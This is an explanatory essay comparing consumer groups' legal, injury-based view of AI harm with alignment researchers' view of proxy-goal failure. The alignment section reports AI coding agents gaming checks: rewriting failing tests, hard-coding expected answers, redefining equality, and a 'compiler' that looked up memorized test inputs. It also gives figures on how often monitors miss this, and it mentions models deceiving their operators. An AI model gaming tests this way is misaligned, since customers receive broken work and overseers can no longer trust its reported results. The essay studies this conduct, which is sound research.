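# How consumer organizations and alignment researchers define AI harm

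## Who the two groups are and the terms they use

Consumer organizations and alignment researchers both believe that artificial intelligence (AI) harms people or may do so in the future, but the two groups grew out of different problems and use the word "harm" differently. A consumer organization is a non-profit that represents buyers and users of products through testing, complaints, lawsuits and lobbying. Alignment researchers work on technical methods for making AI systems pursue what people intend and for detecting when the systems do not.

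Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient she can stop taking her medicine because that is what she seems to want to hear. A consumer advocate will ask what injury followed, what the company had promised about the product and who should pay. An alignment researcher will ask why training led the model to give such answers, and whether a more capable model with the same defect could do something worse.

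### Consumer organizations

The consumer movement began with product testing. In February 1936, striking employees of Consumers' Research, an older American testing body, started Consumers Union, now called Consumer Reports after its magazine. It has never taken advertising (Nonprofit Quarterly, *Consumer Reports a Nonprofit Icon with Business Model Questions*), and it built its credibility by buying the goods it tested instead of accepting them from manufacturers (EBSCO, *Consumers Union of the United States*). Similar groups formed elsewhere after the Second World War. In 1960, five consumer organizations, at least one of them American, founded what is now Consumers International, at first mainly to help testing organizations exchange information (Consumers International, *Our Impact*).

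Testing can tell buyers which toaster is safe, but it cannot oblige anyone to make a safe one, so the consumer movement also needed a language of rights. *Special Message to the Congress on Protecting the Consumer Interest* (Kennedy, 1962) set out four. The right to safety protects people against the sale of goods hazardous to health or life. The right to be informed covers both freedom from misleading claims and access to the facts a buyer needs. The right to choose means a variety of products at competitive prices, and the right to be heard means that governments weigh consumer interests when they make policy. Kennedy wanted new law because technological change had left ordinary buyers unable to judge what they bought. The typical supermarket had gone from about 1,500 food items before the Second World War to over 6,000, and nine in ten prescriptions were for drugs unknown twenty years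 earlier.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted guidelines for consumer protection in April 1985, after a ten-year campaign by Consumers International and its members. The guidelines cover enforcement bodies and systems of redress. They were expanded in 1999 and revised in 2015, according to UNCTAD's *United Nations Guidelines for Consumer Protection*. They are not binding on governments, but many countries have modeled laws on them.

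Several organizations in this tradition now campaign on AI. BEUC, the Brussels federation of Europe's national consumer groups, was founded nine days before Kennedy sent his message. It lobbies EU institutions and takes no corporate money. According to its *Financial Information*, its income in 2024 was €6.8 million, of which 35.2% came from an EU operating grant, 29.9% from foundation projects and 27.6% from membership fees.

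The Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, has written two of the consumer movement's longest discussions of AI harm. *Ghost in the Machine* (2023) covers the harms of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. On the day it was published, consumer groups from 14 European countries asked their national authorities to investigate such systems, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). *Breaking Free* (2026) devotes one chapter to AI as part of a larger complaint that dominant companies let their services decay once customers can no longer leave. One of its examples is the customer-service chatbot that keeps people from reaching a person they could complain to.

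The council does not fully fit the definition of a consumer organization. In *Consumer information* (2019), the Norwegian Ministry of Children and Families described it as a state administrative body under the ministry, although it campaigns independently and accepts nothing from private companies.

Consumers International has more than 200 member organizations in over 100 countries and does not handle individual complaints. Member contributions are the core of its funding, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists foundations, governments and the private sector as sources.

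Consumer Reports is by far the richest of these organizations in the United States. Its *Financials* for the year to May 2025 lists revenue of $244 million, including $208 million from subscriptions and other sales. About 5% of its spending, $12 million, went to advocacy and education. Its large donors include the Ford and Sloan foundations.

The Consumer Federation of America is an association of nearly 200 non-profit groups that does research and lobbies Congress, regulators and state legislatures. Trade unions and co-operatives helped create it, according to its *Our History* page, and it receives member dues and foundation grants. US PIRG, the national arm of a network of state Public Interest Research Groups, publishes investigations, drafts model laws and litigates. According to PIRG's *About Us*, the network takes no corporate or government money and relies on small donations. But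 Annenberg Classroom's *U.S. PIRG* reports that in 2008 foundation grants brought in about as much as individuals did.

Privacy and child-safety groups often campaign alongside these organizations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, works through advocacy, research and litigation. It refuses corporate and government sponsorship, but EPIC's *Cy Pres Awards* explains that it accepts class-action settlement money that courts direct to organizations with related aims. Fairplay opposes marketing to children. Its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, led to limits on YouTube's data collection. Fairplay's *Our Mission* states that it also refuses corporate donations. Common Sense Media rates films, apps and AI products for families. Unlike EPIC and Fairplay, it works with AI companies and takes their money.

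### Alignment researchers

Alignment research began with a worry about machines that did not yet exist. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine that works too fast for them to interfere in time had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. If both were right, a small error in a machine's purpose could become very hard to correct.

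For decades few people worked on the problem. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later devoted itself to the problem, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). Machine-learning researchers then restated it in a form they could test with experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues asked how to prevent faults that don't require superhuman intelligence, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to finish sooner or covering a mess so that its sensors no longer detect it.

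The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now do much of the alignment research. Independent non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research test models or study ways of controlling them. Universities also have research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the British government set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023.

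The funders are also few. AI companies pay their own researchers. The largest outside donor for years has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded much of the rest, and governments have begun to contribute.

An alignment researcher may work for the company whose product a consumer organization is complaining about. The job gives the researcher access to training data and model internals, which outsiders rarely get, but it also gives the employer some power over what the researcher publishes. Most consumer organizations can publish what they like, but they can examine the product only from the outside.

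Common Sense Media has tried to join the two positions by launching a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2026). The institute, modeled on independent car crash tests, will test the AI products children use most and publish the results. It will also build evaluations, or structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, that developers can run themselves. Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, and it works with Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The annual budget starts at $20 million, and the funders have no say in the research, according to Common Sense Media's statement to CNN, which KRDO carried.

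One reason to believe the assurance is that Common Sense Media has rated OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk", as Tech Policy Press noted in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Still, Fairplay and EPIC would not take the money, so it helps to check whether a "child-safety group" accepts such funding.

AI ethics researchers form a third group. They study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and the concentration of power, mostly at universities and independent institutes. In the well-known paper *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Ethics researchers share consumer organizations' interest in present injuries and the companies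 responsible for them, but like alignment researchers, they are trained in machine learning methods.

Because of this overlap, writers on AI policy can easily attribute one group's views to another. A survey of ethics researchers' opinions, or a count of how seldom they cite alignment papers, is evidence only about ethics researchers. Evidence that BEUC or Consumer Reports shares their views has to come from those organizations' own publications.

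### How a chatbot is built

Several stages lie between raw text and the app on a telephone, and an injury can originate in any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

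Developers then train the model on sample conversations and apply preference training, which adjusts it so that it produces more of the answers that human or automated raters prefer. In a common version, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

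If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The scores reflect truth and the user's welfare only to the extent that the raters considered them. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards based on direct computer checks of the answers.

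Alignment researchers played a large part in inventing this stage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to specify in code. The technique later helped turn language models into products that millions of people could use, which made them a concern for consumer organizations.

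Before a conversation starts, the company running the service usually adds a system prompt. These written instructions, generally hidden from the user, set the chatbot's role, tone and limits. The product interface around the model includes the warnings, age checks, memory of past conversations, notifications, advertisements, price and cancellation button. One company may train the model and another may write the prompt and design the app, so the same model can be a homework tutor in one product and a romantic companion in another.

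Consumer organizations usually examine the finished product. For Consumers International's *The Consumer Experience of Generative AI* (2024), advocates from member groups entered prepared prompts into three chatbots that draw on outside documents when they answer, then filled in a survey. The final data came from 33 participants in 19 countries. They reported invented or unfaithful content from all three chatbots, most often when they had asked for an argument. Between 46% and 56% of responses included citations, depending on the prompt. All the chatbots advised against seeking medical advice from them but often gave it anyway, and in at least a quarter of cases, participants believed they saw advertising in or beside the medical answer.

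Consumers International acknowledged that this was neither a representative sample nor a controlled trial. The participants were also professional consumer advocates, so it is unsurprising that 88% of them worried about the effect of generative AI on consumer rights. The findings about the products are more useful than those about opinion, because any customer can encounter a chatbot that warns against medical advice and then supplies it, however few people took part in the testing.

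Such a test cannot show where the fault came from. The warning might come from preference training, a line in the system prompt or a separate filter, and each would need a different fix. Alignment researchers usually work on the model itself, during training or in evaluations before release, and are better placed to find the cause. But they often test the model without the finished product's prompt and interface, so they may miss a danger that the product adds or report one that it removes.

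### Harm, hazard and risk

Product-safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which public argument about AI tends to conflate. In the standard engineering definition, a harm is injury to health or damage to property or the environment. Consumer organizations also count loss of money, privacy and choice as harms, and the law has its own tests for which injuries count. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

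A chatbot that sometimes states the wrong dose of a medicine is a hazard, even if nobody has yet relied on it. A patient who takes the wrong dose and falls ill has suffered a harm. The risk depends on how often the error occurs, how many people act on it and how sick they become. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which makes a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths equal to one certain death. Some people doubt that these are equally bad, or that anyone can estimate such a small probability well enough to do the calculation.

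Under these definitions, misalignment is a hazard: a gap between the goals a system's behavior pursues and what the people it should serve intend. Researchers who find in a laboratory test that a model deceives its operators have found a possible source of injury, but not an injured person. Consumer organizations more often start with an injured person and trace the injury back to a company.

The distinction between harms and hazards does not match the division between the two groups, though. Kennedy complained in 1962 that companies could sell new drugs without first proving that they worked. Tests had failed to support at least one of the makers' claims for more than a fifth of the new drugs listed in one drug reference since 1956. He asked Congress to require proof that drugs worked before they were sold, rather than wait for patients to be hurt.

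## The consumer view: harm as an injury a company causes

Kennedy's demand that drug makers prove their drugs worked rested on the principle, older than the consumer movement, that sellers are responsible for what their products do to the people who use them. Consumer organizations apply the same principle to chatbots. A chatbot has a maker, who decided to release it, and users, who give money, data or attention in exchange for using it. Legislatures and courts established long ago how to decide whether a maker is liable for a user's injury, and the general bans on unfair and deceptive selling contain no exception for chatbots.

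A large practical advantage of this approach is that regulators do not need to explain why a product causes harm. An inspector can find that a space heater sets fire to curtains without a theory of combustion, and a regulator can find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice without knowing which part of the neural network produced it or whether the model "wanted" anything. The regulator can leave the cause to the company, which has the engineers and the records. Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues add a political reason for concentrating on injuries to real people in *Generating Harms*, EPIC's second report on generative AI. They argue that this focus leads the public to ask why companies are allowed to put unproven technology into sensitive parts of life, and pushes the authorities to act for the people they serve.

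### Four legal tests

The main US statute is the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose Section 5 prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove three things, which Congress wrote into the act in 1994:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
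2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC can act before anyone is harmed, because a practice only has to be "likely to cause" substantial injury. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small loss to very many people can be substantial, so taking two dollars from each of a million customers would count as a $2 million injury. A risk to health can also count. Emotional distress alone ordinarily does not, which makes it harder to complain about a chatbot that caused only distress.

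The FTC set out a separate test for deception in 1983. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. If the company aimed it at a particular group, such as the sick, the FTC judges it from the position of a reasonable member of that group. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

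European law emphasizes the buyer's decision. Under the general clause of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behavior of the average consumer. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of an honest trader. A practice materially distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and thereby causes them to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The directive has separate rules on misleading and aggressive practices and a blacklist of practices that are always unfair.

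Professional diligence is the vaguer of the two conditions. In a policy brief, DSA Observatory (2026) proposed "digital professional diligence", under which a company would breach its duty if it exploited its online advantage over users or their online vulnerability.

US courts generally recognize three kinds of defect that can make a company liable when its product injures someone. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, like a bottle with a crack in it. A design or warning is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Companies are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, which means they are responsible for resulting injuries even if they took all reasonable care. For designs and warnings, courts in many states in effect ask whether the company was careless.

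In the EU, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A 2024 directive explicitly applies this test to software, including AI systems, and counts medically recognized psychological injury as damage. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Chatbots posing as therapists

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups asked regulators to investigate chatbots that pose as mental-health professionals. Their *Complaint and Request for Investigation* concerns Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, two services where users can create and talk to chatbot characters. The groups alleged that therapist characters impersonated licensed professionals, gave out made-up license numbers and falsely claimed that conversations were confidential.

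The complaint went to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental-health licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C. Including the boards was shrewd because they can act against unlicensed practice even if no patient got worse. The signers included EPIC, Common Sense Media, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers, whose members have their own stake in who may offer therapy.

The alleged facts fit deception best. A license number is a specific claim about the service that anyone can check against a state register. The FTC presumes that such express claims are material, and people probably care about a therapist's license number only because it helps them decide whether to trust the therapist. The promise of confidentiality matters because it affects what people disclose. As Fergusson and colleagues point out, someone who asks a chatbot for mental-health advice does not expect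 the company to train the bot on the conversation.

The companies could dispute whether a reasonable person would believe any of this. Character.AI shows users notices that its characters are not real people, and it has added warnings to characters that users name "therapist" or "doctor". A regulator could answer that the reasonable person here is someone in distress seeking help, and that a notice at the edge of the screen does little to counter a character's repeated claims to be licensed. The FTC has long held that fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

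It is harder to say who stated the license number. A user may have written the character's description and the model then generated the number, in which case nobody at the company wrote either. The company runs the service and could stop characters from claiming licenses. But the FTC developed its test on advertisements that someone at a company had approved, and a company can argue that it never made this claim.

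Unfairness requires an actual or likely injury, and a false license number is not in itself an injury. Regulators would want evidence that users followed bad advice or put off seeing a real therapist. People who confide in a therapist chatbot are often already unwell, so one who deteriorates might have done so anyway. The other two elements are easier to show. A user who believes in the license cannot reasonably avoid a danger that it conceals. The company would argue that its chatbots benefit users by comforting them at three in the morning for little or no money. But the coalition is challenging the impersonation, and the chatbots could give the same comfort without the false license.

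A defect claim has one strong element, since a filter that prevents characters from claiming professional licenses looks like a cheap alternative design. But only a person who can show that the defect injured them can bring the claim, so a coalition of organizations can't. US courts are also still working out whether an app is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims about the design of Character.AI's app go forward, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

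In Europe, a false statement about a trader's qualifications can be a misleading practice if it is likely to affect a transactional decision. Paying for a subscription is clearly such a decision, but it is less clear that confiding in a free chatbot is one.

Consumer organizations describe AI harm as something a company does to a person, but their best legal tool against therapist chatbots is a rule against false statements, which requires no injury. They can therefore complain before they can count the victims, though no one has to act on the complaint. More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) still listed chatbots that pretend to be therapists or lawyers among the problems it wanted the FTC to address.

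### Lists of harm

A legal test decides one case at a time, so consumer and privacy groups have drawn up lists to describe the full range of AI harms. EPIC's lists are the most systematic. Its two *Generating Harms* reports, the first published in May 2023 and the second a year later, take their categories from two older schemes.

EPIC uses two accounts of harm to analyze generative AI, topic by topic. The first is *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove. They were responding to American judges who threw out privacy lawsuits because the plaintiffs could not show a concrete injury. People whose data leaks may lose no money, so Citron and Solove named the other things they do lose. The second is Joy Buolamwini's taxonomy of harms from automated decisions, such as a program's rejection of a job or loan application. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost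 in the Machine* is instead organized around the problems that the technology creates.

| List | Sorts by | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Citron and Solove | What the person loses | Physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms |
| Buolamwini | What an automated decision takes away | Loss of opportunity, economic loss, social stigmatization |
| EPIC, 2023 | Topic, then type of loss | Information manipulation; harassment and impersonation; data collection; data security; intellectual property; climate; labor; discrimination; market power |
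| EPIC, second report | Topic, then type of loss | Elections; privacy; data degradation; licensing of content for AI |
| Norwegian Consumer Council, 2023 | Problem the technology creates | Concentrated power; manipulation and false output; bias; privacy; security and fraud; replacement of human contact; environment; labor; intellectual property |

The chapter on elections in EPIC's second report shows how the method works. Fergusson and colleagues describe robocalls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. They then list the harms that AI-generated election content can cause. Donors may lose money to fraudulent appeals, candidates may lose their reputations, and people who fall for a fake may feel ashamed. Voters lose the ability to make an informed choice, which is a harm to autonomy. The report also lists discrimination,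 because marginalized groups are often the targets. Finally, it adds "societal" harm, a category that fits neither of the older schemes, for the loss of trust in government and voting.

The second report also has a separate chapter on privacy, because the first had treated it mostly as a factor in other harms. It has no chapter on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, or on AI agents, which take actions such as buying goods as well as producing text. Most of the public debate about both came later.

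Some of the demands in *Ghost in the Machine* follow from the harms it describes. The council wanted consumers to have a right to an explanation, and a right to object, when a generative system makes a decision that significantly affects them. It also wanted them to be able to deal with a human being where appropriate and to have a right to compensation. Consumer groups, it argued, should be able to go to court on behalf of many people at once.

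These lists help identify losses that a narrower inquiry would miss. Under EPIC's types, for example, a user deceived by the therapist chatbot has suffered a harm to autonomy even if the advice was sound, because the user did not know who or what was giving it. The lists are much less useful for setting priorities. Their categories overlap, so one scam can appear under three of them, and they do not show how likely a harm is or how it compares with others. They also do not sort harms by technical cause, which an engineer needs to know to prevent the next false answer.

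### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to replace the 2005 directive. The act would turn the existing rules on unfair practices into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states without the need for national laws. It would also add rules on addictive design and on dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of member governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act comes into force.

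Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behavior. The wording resembles a ban in the EU's Digital Services Act, but that ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already governs. Ten dark patterns would go on the blacklist, and the Commission could add others without the full legislative process.

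The most important change for free chatbots is in Article 3(3), which counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Suppose a user means to close a companion app at ten o'clock, the chatbot pleads with him not to leave, and he stays for another hour without paying anything. If staying counts as a transactional decision, a regulator only has to show that the practice fell short of professional diligence and impaired his ability to decide. Otherwise, the last step of the material-distortion test is not met, however crude the pleading was. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the change clarifies an interpretation that had already emerged under the old directive. Putting that interpretation in the text would still make it harder for a company to contest.

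Under Article 5(3), authorities may judge a practice that affects a vulnerable group from that group's position instead of the average consumer's. The 2005 directive ties vulnerability to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal would refer to disability, age, credulity or any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

Sibony and colleagues welcome this as a recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital-rights network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable is apparently no longer enough, since loneliness, exhaustion or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The wording supports both readings. It covers a recently bereaved person whom the old categories might have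 missed, but "of such gravity" could exclude someone who is merely lonely, and lonely people are an obvious market for companion chatbots.

Chatbots also come up in the rules on addictive design. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 lists "certain AI interactions", along with autoplay, endless scrolling and engagement streaks, as features that can encourage compulsive use. It mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered making companies disable them by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in. Letting users turn a feature off is weak protection if the reason for regulating it is that people find it hard to stop using.

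Two further articles cover AI agents that make contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains that they apply to software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention, and that they would still apply if the user approved every purchase. Consumers using such an agent for the first time would have to choose one of three settings: confirm every contract, confirm only some (such as those above a set price), or let the agent conclude contracts alone. They could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity. As Dolejš describes them, these rules cover buying and would not apply to an agent that deletes its owner's files.

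The Commission itself could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, countries would have to set their maximum fine at no less than 4% of the company's turnover in the affected countries. A company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion, including €5 billion in those countries, could owe up to €3 billion in a Commission case and up to €200 million in a national case where the maximum was 4%.

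BEUC had welcomed the plan the day before in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, called the act a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control over the time and money they spend online, and urged the Parliament and Council to stand firm. BEUC picked out familiar online selling practices, such as influencer marketing, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and false "low stock" warnings, but did not mention chatbots or AI agents.

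### Whether deception law reaches into training

Consumer organizations usually want regulators to read deception law broadly, but in 2026 the Consumer Federation of America opposed a very broad reading by the FTC. The dispute began with a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. The order cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as one that might force models to produce false results. The FTC then requested comment on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems.

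If a company sells an assistant as accurate while deliberately training it to give answers the company knows are less accurate, the company is likely to mislead buyers about something that matters to them. Those are the ordinary elements of deception. They don't limit the inquiry to advertisements, so a decision about training data or raters' instructions could be part of the evidence.

In its comment of 31 July, Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC to withdraw the statement entirely. The federation accepted that Section 5 covers false claims about AI products and wanted the commission to pursue them. But it argued that the FTC would police outputs "subjectively" and call them deceptive when they conflicted with a political agenda. It also disputed the claim that Section 5 can override state AI laws. The FTC acknowledged in the draft that the act has no express provision for this,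 and the federation pointed out that proposals in Congress to override those laws had repeatedly failed.

This comment is in some tension with the therapist complaint, in which the federation asked the same agency to treat a chatbot's output as deceptive. The two positions are consistent if the agency should act on statements that someone can check but not on those whose accuracy is in dispute. A license number can be checked against the state register, but no register lists the right answer to a contested question about race or history, or the fair score for a job applicant, and a regulator who rules on such answers is choosing sides. This distinction is hard to apply because preference training shapes all of these answers at once. A company that knowingly trained its model to flatter users while advertising its accuracy would also be suppressing accuracy, and many consumer advocates would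 presumably welcome an FTC objection.

The federation was more worried about who applies the test. It protested the removal of two commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and cited the FTC's decision in December 2025 to set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that the federation accuses of facilitating fake reviews on a large scale. Section 5 had not changed in the meantime, but because the law relies on words like "substantial" and "reasonable", the protection consumers get depends on how much the people enforcing it want to protect them.

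### Harms without a buyer

The obvious objection to the consumer view is that many people hurt by AI never bought or used the product involved. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video may never have heard of the tool that made it. Fergusson and colleagues give the example of a parent who posts a photograph of their children on social media, which an AI developer then scrapes for training. The parent made no transactional decision about the developer's product, so the European distortion test does not apply.

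The tests also protect people who are not a company's customers. For decades, American courts have let bystanders sue over defective products, and the EU's product-liability rules protect any injured person, whether or not they bought the product. The FTC has brought unfairness cases against data brokers for tracking people who had never dealt with them, treating those people as consumers even though they were not customers. Other laws cover some of what these tests miss. After the Biden robocalls, the Federal Communications Commission declared that existing restrictions on artificial voices apply to calls with AI-generated voices.

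But all of this still depends on finding people who have been hurt, or are likely to be, and a company whose conduct explains it. The loss of trust in elections that EPIC calls a societal harm has millions of victims, but each has lost something too small and vague to bring before a court, and the fakes may come from a dozen tools made by different firms. EPIC's election proposals reflect this by including new criminal laws, duties on AI developers to filter known falsehoods, and duties on social media companies, none of which requires an injured consumer to come forward. The consumer tests fit even less well when a model deceives its operators inside the developer's laboratory, before the company has sold it to anyone.

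## The alignment view: harm as the result of pursuing the wrong goal

Alignment researchers trace harm to a gap between the goal a system pursues and the goal people had for it. Developers can rarely write down everything they want, so they train a system on something they can measure instead. In its strongest form, the alignment view is that a system trained on an imperfect measure can do damage nobody intended, and that the damage grows with the system's abilities. A central example for these researchers is a model that deceives its operators before anyone has bought it, a case that fits poorly under consumer law.

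Improving a system that has the wrong goal may make it more dangerous, because it gets better at pursuing that goal. By contrast, most product failures happen because the product does its job badly, so improving it solves the problem. Worn brakes, for example, can be replaced with better ones.

### How a proxy fails

The mechanism has four steps:

1. People have an intended goal, such as a program that works.
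2. They cannot measure the goal directly, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually rises and falls with it. For a program, the proxy might be the number of automated tests it passes.
3. Training optimizes the proxy, which means that it strengthens whatever behavior raises the score.
4. The proxy and the goal diverge, because some behavior raises the score without serving the goal.

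The proxy may have been sensible at first. Among programs that people write in the ordinary way, those that pass more tests usually work better. Optimization weakens this connection because it favors anything that raises the score, including tricks no ordinary programmer would try. Researchers call the result reward hacking. Sycophancy can arise the same way when the proxy is raters' approval.

Suppose a program has ten features, each with its own test, and a bug has broken three of the features. The developer gives a coding agent one point for each test that passes. If the agent tries to fix the bug, it has a 60% chance of succeeding, in which case all ten tests pass; otherwise, only seven pass. The agent can also rewrite the three failing tests so that they accept wrong answers.

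| | Repair the program | Alter the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8 | 10 |
| Features that work, on average | 8.8 | 7 |

The agent gets a higher reward when it alters the tests, so training makes it do this more often, even though the customer is left with three broken features. This can happen without any ill will on the agent's part.

The developer could inspect the work and give no points for tampering. If inspection catches tampering with probability p, tampering earns 10 × (1 − p) points on average, which falls below 8.8 once p exceeds 12%. But training favors whichever trick inspectors catch least often, and one they catch only 5% of the time still earns 9.5 on average.

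Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often real agents cheat on tests. They altered the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written specification, for example by demanding the answer 3 where the correct answer was 2. The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and report any contradiction. No program that followed the specification could pass the altered tests, so an agent that passed must have cheated.

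When one test was altered, OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of tasks involving large, realistic programs and 2.9% of simpler tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Automated monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42–65% on the realistic ones. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but it also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes similar shortcuts, including tampering with the test machinery and searching online for an already published fix.

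### Whether the damage grows with ability

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues expected such failures to become more serious as reinforcement learning (training by reward) became more widely used, systems and their settings became more complex, and systems gained more autonomy. They argued that a system that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, whereas one that controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct.

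More capable systems do not necessarily cheat more often. If the agent in the worked example could repair the program 95% of the time, honest work would earn 9.85 points on average, and the advantage of tampering would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.15. But people also give more capable agents harder tasks, which lowers the chance of honest success again.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found both effects. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data-reading program to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that checked whether those features worked together, as the specification required. The "reward hacking gap" is the share of visible tests an agent passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

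Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, though none had a gap of zero. The gap also grew with the amount of code, rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase among the worst tenth of runs. In the largest tasks it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

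The name "reward hacking gap" is a slight overstatement, because an agent that honestly tried to make the features work together and failed would have the same gap as one that gamed the tests. In one case, though, there is little doubt that the agent gamed them. It was asked for a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and instead produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorized test inputs.

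In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The evidence so far does not support a simple rule that more capable models fail more often. It is easier to defend the claim that a failure can do more damage when the system is more capable and has more access.

### Bad specification, wrong generalization and misuse

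Amodei and colleagues defined an AI accident as a case in which a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong.

The designer may have specified the wrong objective, as with a robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. An office-cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep lost cellphones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. The learning process may also be faulty even when the objective is right. A robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or bring habits that were safe in an office to a factory floor.

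The factory example concerns a system that meets conditions unlike those in its training. Researchers now distinguish two ways such a system can fail. It may perform poorly, or it may remain skillful but pursue a goal that only looked right during training. The second failure, called goal misgeneralization, is more worrying.

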